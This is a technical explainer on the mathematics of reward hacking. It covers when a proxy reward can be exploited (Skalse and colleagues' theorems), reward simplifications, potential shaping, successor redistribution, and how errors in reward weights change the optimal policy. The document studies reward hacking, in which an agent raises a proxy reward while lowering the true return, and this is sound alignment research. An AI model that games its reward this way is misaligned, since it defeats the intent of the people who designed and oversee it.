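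2. Suppose that at some policy in the open subset the two gradients are both non-zero and don't point the same way. Some direction then raises J₁ and lowers J₂. Take a tiny step forward along it to one policy and a tiny step back to another. J₁ ranks the forward policy higher and J₂ ranks the backward policy higher.
3. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. By the rigidity in step 1, they lie along a common line at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. Neither gradient is ever zero there, so they can't change from pointing the same way to pointing in opposite directions.
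4. Now walk through policies that all have the same J₁. The path is always at right angles to the gradient of J₁, and therefore also to that of J₂, so J₂ stays the same too. Such a path connects any two policies with equal J₁, because slicing a convex polytope with a plane gives a single piece. Policies that tie under J₁ therefore tie under J₂. Since the gradients point the same way, J₂ rises whenever J₁ does, and the two rank all policies alike. Continuity extends this to policies that never take some action.

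These steps hold whether the two returns differ because of the reward or because of the transition probabilities, so Theorem 1 follows as a special case. Two equivalent rewards in the same environment give returns that are straight-line functions of each other, but with two equivalent transition models, J₂ can be any increasing function of J₁, because the ratio between the gradients can change from policy to policy.

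If an agent plans far ahead, a tiny error in its model can reverse the ranking of two policies by a sizeable margin. The paper's example is an environment with two states. State 0 gives a reward of 1 per step, and state 1 gives no reward and cannot be left. In the true environment, action 0 is safe, and action 1 moves the agent to state 1 with probability δ. The agent's model swaps the two actions. With a discount rate of 0.9, always taking the safe action returns 10, and always taking the risky one returns 10/(1 + 9δ), which is 9 if δ is 1/81, or about 1.2 percent. The model therefore assigns 9 to the safe policy and 10 to the risky one.

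The paper also proves that reversals cannot be worse than this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount rate is 0.9, and the model's error is at most 1/81 in every transition. Then a policy that beats another by more than one point in the model cannot lose to it by more than one point in reality. At a discount rate of 0.99, the same guarantee requires an error of at most about 1/10,000. Reversals are therefore almost unavoidable, but a good enough model and a short enough horizon keep them small.

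### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues use their theorem to argue against the common hope that a reward function for one narrow task could be safe even though it omits nearly everything people value. If the proxy rewards only dishwashing and the true reward reflects people's broader values, the pair is hackable, because the proxy isn't trivial and doesn't rank all behaviour as the true reward does. As in the tie argument, the proxy gives the same reward to a careful robot and a clumsy one that washes dishes equally well but knocks over vases. If the clumsy robot becomes slightly more reliable with the dishes, the proxy ranks it higher.

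They conclude that reward functions must either encode broad human values or risk hacking. Because they suspect that encoding those values may be intractable, they suggest that methods other than maximising a reward may be more promising. Two examples are imitation learning, in which the agent copies demonstrations, and a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. They also think that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable. They advise using these rewards only for training in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

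The theorem supports this advice less directly than it seems to, and Skalse and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. Their results cover only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current step, not on the history. Their definition also counts every reversal, including harmless ones. A dishwashing robot could in principle do something with a low proxy return and an enormous true return, such as solving climate change. This makes the pair hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do it. They are more worried about simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return, because an agent might find these early in training. Designers would then have reason to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowered the true return.

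## Does limiting the agent's policies bring unhackable pairs back?

Theorem 1 applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, so a designer might look for a smaller set. Skalse and colleagues examine two such restrictions and find that neither brings unhackable pairs back. The first excludes policies with a low proxy return, which a competent learning algorithm is unlikely to end up with. The second keeps only policies that are close to deterministic, which many algorithms produce.

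### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

A policy is ε-suboptimal if its return is within ε of the highest possible return. It is δ-deterministic if, in every state, it takes some action with probability at least δ.

The first set contains an open subset because an optimal policy can be changed to give every other action a tiny probability in each state. Return changes continuously with the action probabilities, so if the added probabilities are small enough, the return stays well within ε of the best. Every action now has a positive probability, so any small enough further change gives another policy whose return is still within ε of the best. The second set also contains an open subset. If δ is 0.9, for example, a policy that takes one action with probability 0.95 in each state and spreads the rest over all the other actions can change slightly in any direction and stay in the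 set. This holds for any ε above 0 and any δ below 1, so a non-trivial pair that is unhackable on either set must be equivalent.

Allowing only policies within ε of the highest proxy return limits how much their proxy returns can differ, but their true returns can differ by much more. Suppose the cleaning robot's true weights for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1, 1], the proxy weights are [1, 1, 0], and ε = 0.05. The highest proxy return is 2. A robot that cleans all three rooms 99 percent of the time, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy return of 1.98 and a true return of 2.97. A robot that always cleans only the attic and bedroom has a return of 2 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second gains 0.02 of proxy return and loses 0.97 of true return. Both policies are also 0.99-deterministic.

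### Turning a reward until two policies tie

Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies does bring unhackable pairs back, subject to a condition discussed below. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues states that for any reward and any such set, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. The set of all deterministic policies is finite because the environments here have finitely many states and actions.

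The proof is easy to follow in the two-state world. The return under the reward R is 2 + 3x − 4y, where x counts moves from state 0 to state 1 and y counts moves back. The two slopes, 3 and −4, define an arrow in the plane of x and y. Turning this arrow gradually until it points the opposite way reverses every strict preference.

The returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must have equal returns before they can swap places in the ranking. At the first tie, no pair has swapped yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable with R. It isn't equivalent to R, because it gives equal returns to two policies that R ranks differently. It isn't trivial, because only an arrow of length zero gives all four policies equal returns.

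Turning R by a projected angle of about 18 degrees in one direction gives slopes of 1 and −1, the reward from earlier sections that ties "stay put" and "switch". Turning R by about 19 degrees in the other direction gives slopes of 1 and −2, which tie "switch" and "go to 0". Any further turn in either direction makes the pair hackable, until the arrow has gone all the way round.

A full turn of the arrow passes through all 12 strict orders that rewards can produce. The table lists the six in the first half turn, and the other six are the same orders reversed.

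| Order, worst to best | First tie, turning clockwise | First tie, turning anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, go to 0, stay put, go to 1 | Stay put = go to 1 | Switch = go to 0 |
| Go to 0, switch, stay put, go to 1 (R) | Go to 0 = switch | Switch = stay put |
| Go to 0, stay put, switch, go to 1 | Stay put = switch | Switch = go to 1 |
| Go to 0, stay put, go to 1, switch | Go to 1 = switch | Go to 0 = stay put |
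| Stay put, go to 0, go to 1, switch | Stay put = go to 0 | Go to 0 = go to 1 |
| Stay put, go to 1, go to 0, switch | Go to 1 = go to 0 | Stay put = go to 1 |

Each order therefore has exactly two pairs of policies that a reward can tie without reversing or tying any other pair. Some neighbouring policies can't be tied this way. Under R, "stay put" and "go to 1" are neighbours, but any non-trivial reward that ties them also reverses another pair.

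A reward that ties three of the four policies must tie the fourth as well. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found the same obstacle when they asked which tasks a reward can express. In one of their environments, the designer wants to allow three policies and forbid a fourth, but any reward that makes the three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. A reward can still rank all three above the fourth if the three may have different returns. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a full or partial order of the deterministic policies and either constructs a reward that produces it or reports that none exists.

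### Why two policies are not enough

Skalse and colleagues stated Theorem 2 for any finite set with at least two policies whose visit counts differ, but it is false for a set of exactly two. If the only policies are "stay put" and "go to 1", a reward can prefer the first, prefer the second or tie them, and a tie makes it trivial on this set. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either prefer the same policy, which makes them equivalent, or prefer different ones, which makes them hackable.

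*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out the error and adds the missing condition, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The size of the set doesn't matter. Suppose an agent always stays in state 1 and leaves state 0 with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The visit counts of these five policies lie along one edge of the kite. Every reward therefore either ranks the policies by how often they leave state 0, in rising or falling order, or ties them all.

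The original proof needs a path from a reward to its negative that avoids all trivial rewards, and it fails because it treats two policies as if they imposed two equations. On a set of two policies, a reward is trivial if it satisfies one equation, that the two returns are equal. The solutions cut the space of rewards in half, so every path has to cross them. With three policies that are not on one line, a trivial reward must satisfy two independent equations, and a path can go around the solutions as it could go around a pole in a room.

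The corrected theorem still has no counterpart for errors in the agent's model of its environment. The 2026 paper gives an example in which the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The reward is 1 for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1, and 0 otherwise. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes action 0 in both states. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy earns 1 at every step, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between, because it is rewarded in state 0 but not in state 1. All transition models therefore rank the three policies alike, which makes the models equivalent. So a finite policy set doesn't guarantee an unexploitable pair of non-equivalent models.

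Unhackability on two policies is also a very weak guarantee. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method that repairs a proxy by adding a correction, learned from people's comparisons between the behaviour of an agent trained on the current proxy and that of a reference policy. They prove, under assumptions that include error-free comparisons, that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired proxy also ranks the trained policy at least as high as the reference policy, because the trained policy is its optimum. The true reward and the repaired proxy are therefore unhackable on these two policies, but the repaired proxy may still rank any other pair of policies in the wrong order.

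### When a simplification exists

The reward from Theorem 2 need not be a simplification, because it may break ties in the true reward. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite policy set:

1. Group the policies so that each group contains those with equal true return.
2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the others. The results are the directions in which behaviour can change, within the group, without changing the true return.
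3. Count how many of these directions, across all groups, are independent of one another. Call this number T.
4. Count the independent directions in which visit counts differ across the whole policy set. Call this number D.
5. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T is at most D − 2.

This is because a simplification must preserve every tie. Each of the T directions removes one dimension from the space of possible rewards, leaving D − T. If only one dimension is left, the only rewards that preserve the ties are multiples of the true reward. Positive multiples are equivalent to it, negative multiples reverse it, and zero gives a trivial reward, so none of them is a simplification. If at least two dimensions are left, we can turn the reward gradually towards its negative without passing through zero. The first reward along the way that creates a new tie is a simplification.

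A tie counts towards T only if it adds a new direction. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that the agent can pass on either side for the same reward. If policies in several groups differ only in which side they choose, and differ in the same way, that difference counts only once.

They define D as the number of independent visit-count vectors, which is one too many. In the two-state world, this gives 3 instead of 2. The test would then wrongly imply that the reward that ties "stay put" and "switch" has a non-trivial simplification, when any further tie makes all four returns equal. Their proof is sound if D is the number of independent differences between visit-count vectors. The same correction affects the corollary that a reward giving every policy a different return always has a non-trivial simplification. This is false for two policies, or for any other set of policies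 whose visit-count vectors lie on a line.

In the cleaning robot example, each deterministic policy is a list of three zeros and ones, so the policies are the corners of a cube. If the proxy must also be a list of room weights, D is 3.

| True weights | Sets of rooms that tie | T | Non-trivial simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.5, 2] | None | 0 | Yes, for example [1, 1, 1] |
| [1, 2, 3] | Attic and bedroom = kitchen | 1 | Yes, for example [1, 1, 2] |
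| [1, 1, 1] | All single rooms; all pairs of rooms | 2 | No |

In the last row, a simplification must give the three rooms equal weights, so the only options are rescaled versions of the original reward and the zero reward. The linear structure also limits how finely a designer can simplify. A designer who doesn't care about the attic as long as the other two rooms are clean has to give the attic a weight of zero. This ties all four pairs of policies that differ only in the attic, not just the pair in which the other two rooms are clean, and so collapses the cube into a square.

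### Infinite sets without open subsets

Some infinite policy sets contain no open subset. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the same work, compares two such sets. Both involve three policies, A, B and C, whose visit counts form the corners of a triangle.

Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 3, 2 and 0, and proxy returns of 3, 0 and 0. In the first set, the agent can follow A or any mix of B and C. The mixes all have a proxy return of 0 and have true returns between 0 and 2, while A has a return of 3 on both. The proxy ranks the mixes equally and A above them, so it is a simplification of the true reward.

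The second set is all three sides of the triangle, so the agent can also mix A with B or A with C. A mix of 10 percent A and 90 percent C returns 0.3 under both rewards. B has a lower proxy return (0) but a higher true return (2), so the pair is hackable.

On the second set, every proxy is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The proof of Theorem 1 used a direction that raises one return and lowers the other. A line across a triangle can run in any direction, so the agent always has two policies that differ in exactly that direction.

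The kite in the two-state world also allows no interesting unhackable pairs, even though its sides contain only policies that randomise in at most one of the two states. Skalse and colleagues leave open which infinite sets of policies do allow such pairs.

### What a finite set offers in practice

The proxy that Theorem 2 guarantees may be almost as complicated as the true reward. An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies and 523,776 pairs of them. The proof stops rotating the reward as soon as one strict preference becomes a tie, so the resulting proxy can rank every other pair the same way the true reward does. The construction also starts from the true reward, so it can't be used to find a proxy when the true reward is unknown.

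A finite set of policies also allows some error in the proxy, and this second benefit may matter more. Over all policies, the rewards equivalent to R lie on a single ray, apart from differences that don't affect any comparison. Over the four deterministic policies, they fill a wedge about 37 degrees wide, between the two ties. A proxy can therefore be up to about 17 degrees from R in any direction and still rank the four policies correctly. If a designer drew the proxy's four rewards at random from the same bell curve, about one proxy in ten would fall in the wedge. In larger environments, more pairs of policies can swap places, so the wedge is usually much narrower.

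Both benefits require that the agent not randomise freely, but trained agents usually do. Many learning algorithms explore by trying actions at random, and neural networks that output action probabilities rarely set any of them to exactly zero. The proxy with slopes 1 and −1 simplifies R only while the agent is deterministic, and very little randomness is enough to cause a large loss of true return. The policy "stay put" has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. An agent that follows "switch", but stays in state 1 one time in twenty, has a proxy return of 0.017 and a true return of 1.08. Changing from "stay put" to this policy raises the proxy return slightly and lowers the true return by almost half.

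A fixed amount of randomness does no harm in this example. If the agent must take its preferred action with probability exactly 0.95 in each state, it has only four policies, and the proxy is still a simplification of R on them. The proxy is no longer a simplification when the agent can choose how much to randomise in each state.

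## Which changes to a reward leave the agent's preferences unchanged?

Over the set of all policies, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does. The two can still assign very different rewards to individual moves. The proxy can give a large reward for a move that the true reward barely rewards, and a negative reward for a move to which the true reward assigns zero. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve its ranking of policies: potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling.

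### Potential shaping

An agent learns slowly if it seldom collects any reward, so designers often add extra rewards to guide it. These can easily change which behaviour is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind that can't. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as a rough guess at how close the state is to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the designer then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward.

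Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and a discount rate of 0.9. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The potential is 0 at A and 10 at B.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 · 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 · 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
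| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 · 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

The shaped reward looks like a strong push towards B and a stiff fine for leaving it. To see what it does to the return, add up the discounted shaping terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent arrives in the state and subtracted when it leaves. These terms cancel, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, because γᵀ does. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the expected potential of the starting state.

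When the agent starts in A, both rewards give the same returns. Alternating between the states forever has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, each round trip gives 10 and then −10, which is discounted to −9, so the total for the trip is again 1. Moving to B and staying there has a return of 1 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, the agent gets 10 for the move and then −1 per step forever, which adds up to −9 after discounting, so the return is again 1. When the agent starts in B, the shaped reward lowers every return by 10. The return from alternating falls from 4.74 to −5.26, and the return from staying put falls from 0 to −10.

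A bonus that lacks the potential form can change which policy is best. Suppose the goal is to reach B and stay there, so staying in B gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. Starting from A, going to B and staying is worth 9, and alternating between A and B is worth 0. If a designer only adds a bonus of 9 for each move from A to B, the first policy is worth 18 and the second 47.4, so the best policy is now to alternate. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaping to extra rewards that lack the potential form. With the full shaping terms, the two policies are worth 9 and 0 again.

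Shaping rewards around a loop don't always sum to zero, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, though people sometimes explain why shaping preserves preferences by saying that they do. If the potential of B is −10 instead of 10, the shaping term for staying in B is +1, and the agent collects it at every step. The agent still gains nothing overall, because the shaping term for moving from A to B is now −9 and the later rewards add up to exactly 9 after discounting.

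People use shaping because it can change how an agent learns. Many algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets none but starts with Q-values higher by Φ. The two also act alike if adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state doesn't affect how they choose actions, which is true of the usual rule of mostly taking the action with the highest Q-value. A proxy that differs from the true reward only by shaping is unhackable, but an agent that stops training early may end up with a different policy under the proxy than under the true reward.

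### Successor redistribution and positive scaling

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in either case. Changing the two rewards to 3 and −1, or to 101 and −99, keeps the average at 1, so no policy's expected return changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of change, called successor redistribution. Two reward functions differ by successor redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same average over the possible next states. The definition also allows any reward for an impossible move, since the agent never receives it.

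Positive scaling multiplies the reward, and so every return, by a constant greater than zero. The order of the three changes doesn't matter, because any combination of them is equivalent to one shaping, one redistribution and one scaling.

### Why no other change preserves the ranking

Each of the three changes either leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, adds the same constant to all of them, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, so none can alter the ranking of policies. The 2023 paper left open whether any other change preserves the ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that, assuming the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling.

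The proof of the harder direction is easiest to follow with specific numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that may depend on the next state has 10 · 4 · 10 = 400 entries.

1. Return is linear in visit counts. If two linear functions rank every point of the polytope of visit counts alike, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so J₂ = a·J₁ + b for some positive a.
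2. Scale R₁ by a. Then shape it with a potential of −b at every possible starting state and 0 elsewhere, which adds b to every return. The new reward gives every policy the same return as R₂.
3. The difference between these two rewards therefore gives every policy a return of zero. The polytope of visit counts has 10 · 3 = 30 dimensions and doesn't lie in a flat space through the origin, so the condition amounts to 31 independent equations. The rewards that satisfy them form a space of 400 − 31 = 369 dimensions.
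4. Successor redistribution supplies 360 of these, since each of the 40 pairs of state and action has 10 entries and only their average is fixed. Shaping supplies 9 more, one for each state, less one because the average potential of the starting state has to be zero.
5. The two don't overlap. Redistributing a reward of zero leaves the return from each state at zero, but shaping it makes that return −Φ(s), so a change of both kinds must have a potential of zero everywhere. Together they fill all 369 dimensions and leave room for nothing else.

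The fourth step allows for changes that leave every policy's expected return unchanged. In the two-state world with a discount rate of 0.5, R gives 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1, 2 for staying in state 1, and 0 otherwise. A potential of 1 at state 0 and −1 at state 1 averages to zero because each start is equally likely. Shaping R with this potential gives a new reward of −0.5 for staying in state 0, −0.5 for moving to state 1, 1.5 for moving back and 2.5 for staying in state 1. The new reward penalizes moving from state 0 to state 1, which R rewards, yet "go to 1" still returns 3.5, "stay put" 2, "switch" 1 and "go to 0" 0.

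### How much of a reward has no effect

If only the ranking of policies matters, the shaping potential can have any average over the starting states. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the state, action and next state has 400 dimensions. Changes along 370 of them leave the ranking unchanged, 360 from redistributing reward across next states without changing its expected value and 10 from potential shaping. The remaining 30 affect the ranking. In general this number is |S|(|A|−1), which is also the dimension of the polytope of occupancy measures.

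| States | Actions | Reward entries | Removed by redistribution | Removed by shaping | Left to affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 400 | 360 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 4 | 40,000 | 39,600 | 100 | 300 |

The shaped rewards are easy to interpret when the potential Φ(s) is the highest return available from state s. Under R, this return is 3 from state 0 and 4 from state 1. Shaping with this potential gives a reward of 0 for the two optimal actions, moving from state 0 to state 1 and staying in state 1. Staying in state 0 now has a reward of −1.5, and moving from state 1 to state 0 has a reward of −2.5. Every suboptimal action has a negative reward, equal in size to the return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

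The ranking depends only on these two penalties, and since scaling doesn't change it, only their ratio matters. The reward R′, which gives 2 for any move that ends in state 1 and 1 for moving back to state 0, also reduces to two penalties, 2 for staying in state 0 and 1 for leaving state 1. R penalizes leaving state 1 more than staying in state 0, so the two rewards rank "stay put" and "switch" differently. With 10 states, 4 actions and one best action in each state, there are three such penalties per state, or 30 in total.

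### The same change in a different environment

Two rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be in another. Shaping, for example, depends on the discount rate. If the shaped reward for A and B keeps its values of 10, −10 and −1 but the agent discounts at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the original and shaped rewards rank the agent's options differently. Starting from A, alternating still has a higher return under the original reward than moving to B and staying (2.78 versus 1), but staying has a higher return under the shaped reward (6 versus 5.56). The shaping terms no longer cancel, and they leave a bonus of (0.9 − 0.8) · 10 = 1 for every step that ends in B.

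A smaller mismatch in the discount rate can distort the agent's incentives just as much if the potential is larger. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at another state on the way. Adding 90 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracting 100 from the second leaves the detour's value unchanged at a discount rate of 0.9. At 0.89, it raises that value by 1, or by 1,000 if the potential is a thousand times larger.

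Successor redistribution doesn't depend on the discount rate, but it does depend on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid, in which an agent that tries to go right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. The other directions work likewise. Here is one pair of rewards that behaves as they describe:

- The first pays 1 for landing anywhere in the column to the right, −1 for the column to the left and 0 otherwise.
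- The second pays 2 for landing diagonally to the right, but −1 for landing directly to the right. It reverses the signs on the left.

On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for going right, −1 for going left and 0 for going up or down. If the floor stops being slippery, the two rewards become exactly opposite, with the first giving 1 for going right and the second giving −1.

The same thing can happen outside grids. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities for a state and action differ between two environments, redistribution in the first can give that action any average reward in the second. If two probability distributions over next states differ, some assignment of rewards to those states averages zero under one but not under the other. Scaling those rewards leaves the first average at zero and can bring the second to any value. The problem matters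 most when people learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another.

The starting distribution does not affect which reward changes preserve the agent's preferences, provided the agent can still reach every state. This is consistent with the earlier finding that R and R′ rank the four deterministic policies alike when the agent always starts in state 1, because their rankings differ once randomised policies are included. Suppose the agent chooses at random once at the start, going to 1 for ever with probability one third and to 0 for ever otherwise. R ranks this policy above "switch" (1.33 against 0.67), while R′ ranks it below (2 against 2.67).

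In tasks that end, the potential must be zero at every state where an episode ends. Suppose an agent in state A can finish by exit X, with a reward of 1, or exit Y, with a reward of 0.5, and the potential is 10 at Y and 0 elsewhere. With a discount rate of 0.9, shaping raises the reward for exit Y to 9.5, so the agent chooses Y over X. If the process ran forever, the agent would stay at Y and lose 1 per step, and these discounted losses would cancel the 9 it had gained. Because the episode ends at Y, the losses never occur. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives zero potential at these states as the only condition that finite episodes impose on the potential.

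Adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ−1) at every state. This shifts all returns equally if the process never ends, but it can change the optimal policy when episodes end (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Suppose leaving ends the episode with a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0, so the agent should leave. If we add 1 to every reward and γ = 0.9, leaving at once gives a return of 2 and waiting forever gives 10, so the agent should wait.

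The theorem also depends on the reward's inputs. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. With 10 states and 4 actions, it has 40 entries, and the ranking still depends on 30 dimensions. The shaping term γΦ(s′) refers to the next state, so it must be replaced with its average over the possible next states, which is a shaping followed by a redistribution. These rewards lose no generality in one fixed environment, but Skalse and Abate compare environments, so they need rewards that depend on the next state.

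### Shaping as a gradient

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if nothing is known about the transition probabilities, potential shaping is the only addition to a reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthen this result in *Calculus on MDPs* by treating potential shaping as a gradient.

Jenner and colleagues treat potential shaping as a gradient. They draw the environment as a graph, with states as points and possible moves as arrows, and define the gradient of a potential Φ along the arrow from s to s′ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. Without the discount γ, this is just the difference in potential between the two states, like the difference in height between two points on a hill. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the path between them, and the return along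 a path corresponds to that energy. They prove that if a reward's discounted total over an endless path depends only on where the path starts, the reward consists only of shaping.

Calculus also suggests a test for pure shaping, which compares the discounted rewards of a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end states. The difference is the reward's curl around that pair of routes. In the example with A and B, the shaping term gives 0 + 0.9 · 9 = 8.1 for the route A, A, B and 9 − 0.9 · 1 = 8.1 for A, B, B, so its curl is zero. The original reward gives 0.9 and 1, so its curl is not zero. If every pair of moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state, a reward with zero curl everywhere is pure shaping.

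The version by Ng and colleagues assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know that some moves are impossible. For example, an agent in a grid with unknown walls can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues prove that shaping is still the only safe addition in such cases, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next.

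A stricter condition is that two rewards must rank all gambles between paths the same way, including gambles that no policy could produce. Skalse and Abate show that only shaping and positive scaling meet this condition. Requiring two rewards to rank policies the same way under every set of transition probabilities is slightly less strict. Suppose two rewards are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, the first reward is 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and the second reward swaps these values. Under both rewards, policies that take the action more often rank higher, whatever the transition probabilities. But the rewards rank the two outcomes in opposite orders, so they don't differ only by shaping and scaling.

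### Changes that keep only the best policy

If the designer knows the environment and cares only about the optimal policies, many more changes are allowed. Skalse and colleagues describe them exactly. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if some function ψ of states satisfies, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. The expectation is over the next state s′. "Optimal" has a strict sense here, which Skalse and Abate spell out: the policy must take optimal actions in every state, including states it never visits.

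ψ is the new value function, meaning the return that the best policy gets from each state. One can pick any numbers for it, then set the rewards for the optimal actions so that they deliver exactly ψ(s), and set the reward for every other action anywhere below that. This works because the condition makes ψ(s) the largest value, over all actions, of the expected reward plus the discounted ψ of the next state. That is Bellman's optimality equation for R₂, and it has only one solution, the true value function of R₂. The actions that reach the maximum are therefore optimal under R₂, and the condition says they are the same ones as under R₁. In the other direction, if the optimal actions already agree, the value function of R₂ will serve as ψ.

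Setting ψ to zero gives the recipe from the first section, in which the chosen policy's actions have reward 0 and all others have reward −1. Any other negative rewards would work in place of −1. In the two-state world, R has penalties of 1.5 and 2.5, and R′ has penalties of 2 and 1. "Go to 1" is the best policy for both, and for every other pair of positive penalties. The ratio of the penalties affects only how the other policies rank. However, if two actions tie for best under R₁, they must also tie for best under R₂ for the optimal policies to stay the same.

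Once the invisible parts are removed, the rewards equivalent to a given one lie on a single ray, while the rewards that share a unique best action in every state fill a whole region, because each of the 30 penalties can vary independently. A small random error in a reward, including an error in the weights of its parts, therefore almost always changes the ranking of some policies, but a unique best policy stays best if the error is small enough. How small it must be depends on the smallest penalties, since a slight change in reward can make a nearly optimal action better than the best one.

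## Which errors in a reward's weights change the best policy?

Designers seldom set the reward for every move separately. They usually pick a few measurable quantities, known as features, and decide how much each should count. A delivery robot might get 5 for each parcel it delivers and −2 for each collision. Such a reward has the form

R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

where each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. Write μᵢ for the expected discounted total of feature i under a policy. Then J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …, so return is the weights times the policy's feature totals.

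Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this form isn't restrictive, since a feature can be any function of the state. With one feature for every state-action pair, the feature totals are the visit counts and the weights are the reward. With fewer features, the polytope of visit counts becomes a polytope in fewer dimensions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that each of its corners still comes from a deterministic policy.

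### The cone around a corner

Suppose a deterministic policy has feature totals μ*. It is best under the weights w if, for every other deterministic policy with totals μ,

w · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0

Randomised policies add no conditions, because their totals are averages of deterministic ones. Each inequality holds on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. If two sets of weights satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The weights that keep the policy best therefore form a convex cone. Every set of weights lies in the cone of at least one corner.

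An error in the weights leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the weights stay inside that policy's cone, the set of weights for which it is optimal. On a wall of the cone, the policy ties with another. Past the wall, the other policy is strictly better, and the optimum jumps directly from one corner to the next.

Comparing a policy with every other deterministic policy is infeasible in most environments. Brown and Niekum restate a result by Ng and Russell that it is enough to compare the policy with the alternatives that take one different action now and follow the policy afterwards. With 10 states and 4 actions, this leaves 30 inequalities instead of more than a million. If none of these changes helps, the policy satisfies Bellman's optimality equation.

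One example is a grid of six cells, one of which ends the task. The designer chooses one weight for white cells and one for grey. The policy of walking to the end while avoiding the grey cell is best when both weights are negative and the grey weight is low enough to justify the detour. The pairs of weights that meet these conditions form a wedge on a chart with one weight on each axis.

Li and colleagues show that policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in a single state, at least among policies that can't improve on one feature without losing on another. They can still behave very differently, because changing one action can send the agent to very different states.

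### A robot with a small battery

When the cleaning robot could clean every room, any positive proxy weights made cleaning all of them the best policy. Now suppose the robot only has enough battery to clean either the kitchen alone or the attic and bedroom together. The proxy gives each room a weight of 1, so the robot cleans the attic and bedroom for a proxy return of 2.

If the true weights for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the robot is right to choose the attic and bedroom, which give a true return of 2.5 against 2 for the kitchen. If the true weights are [1, 1.5, 3], the same choice still returns 2.5, but the kitchen would return 3. The kitchen is the better choice when its true weight exceeds 2.5, the sum of the other two.

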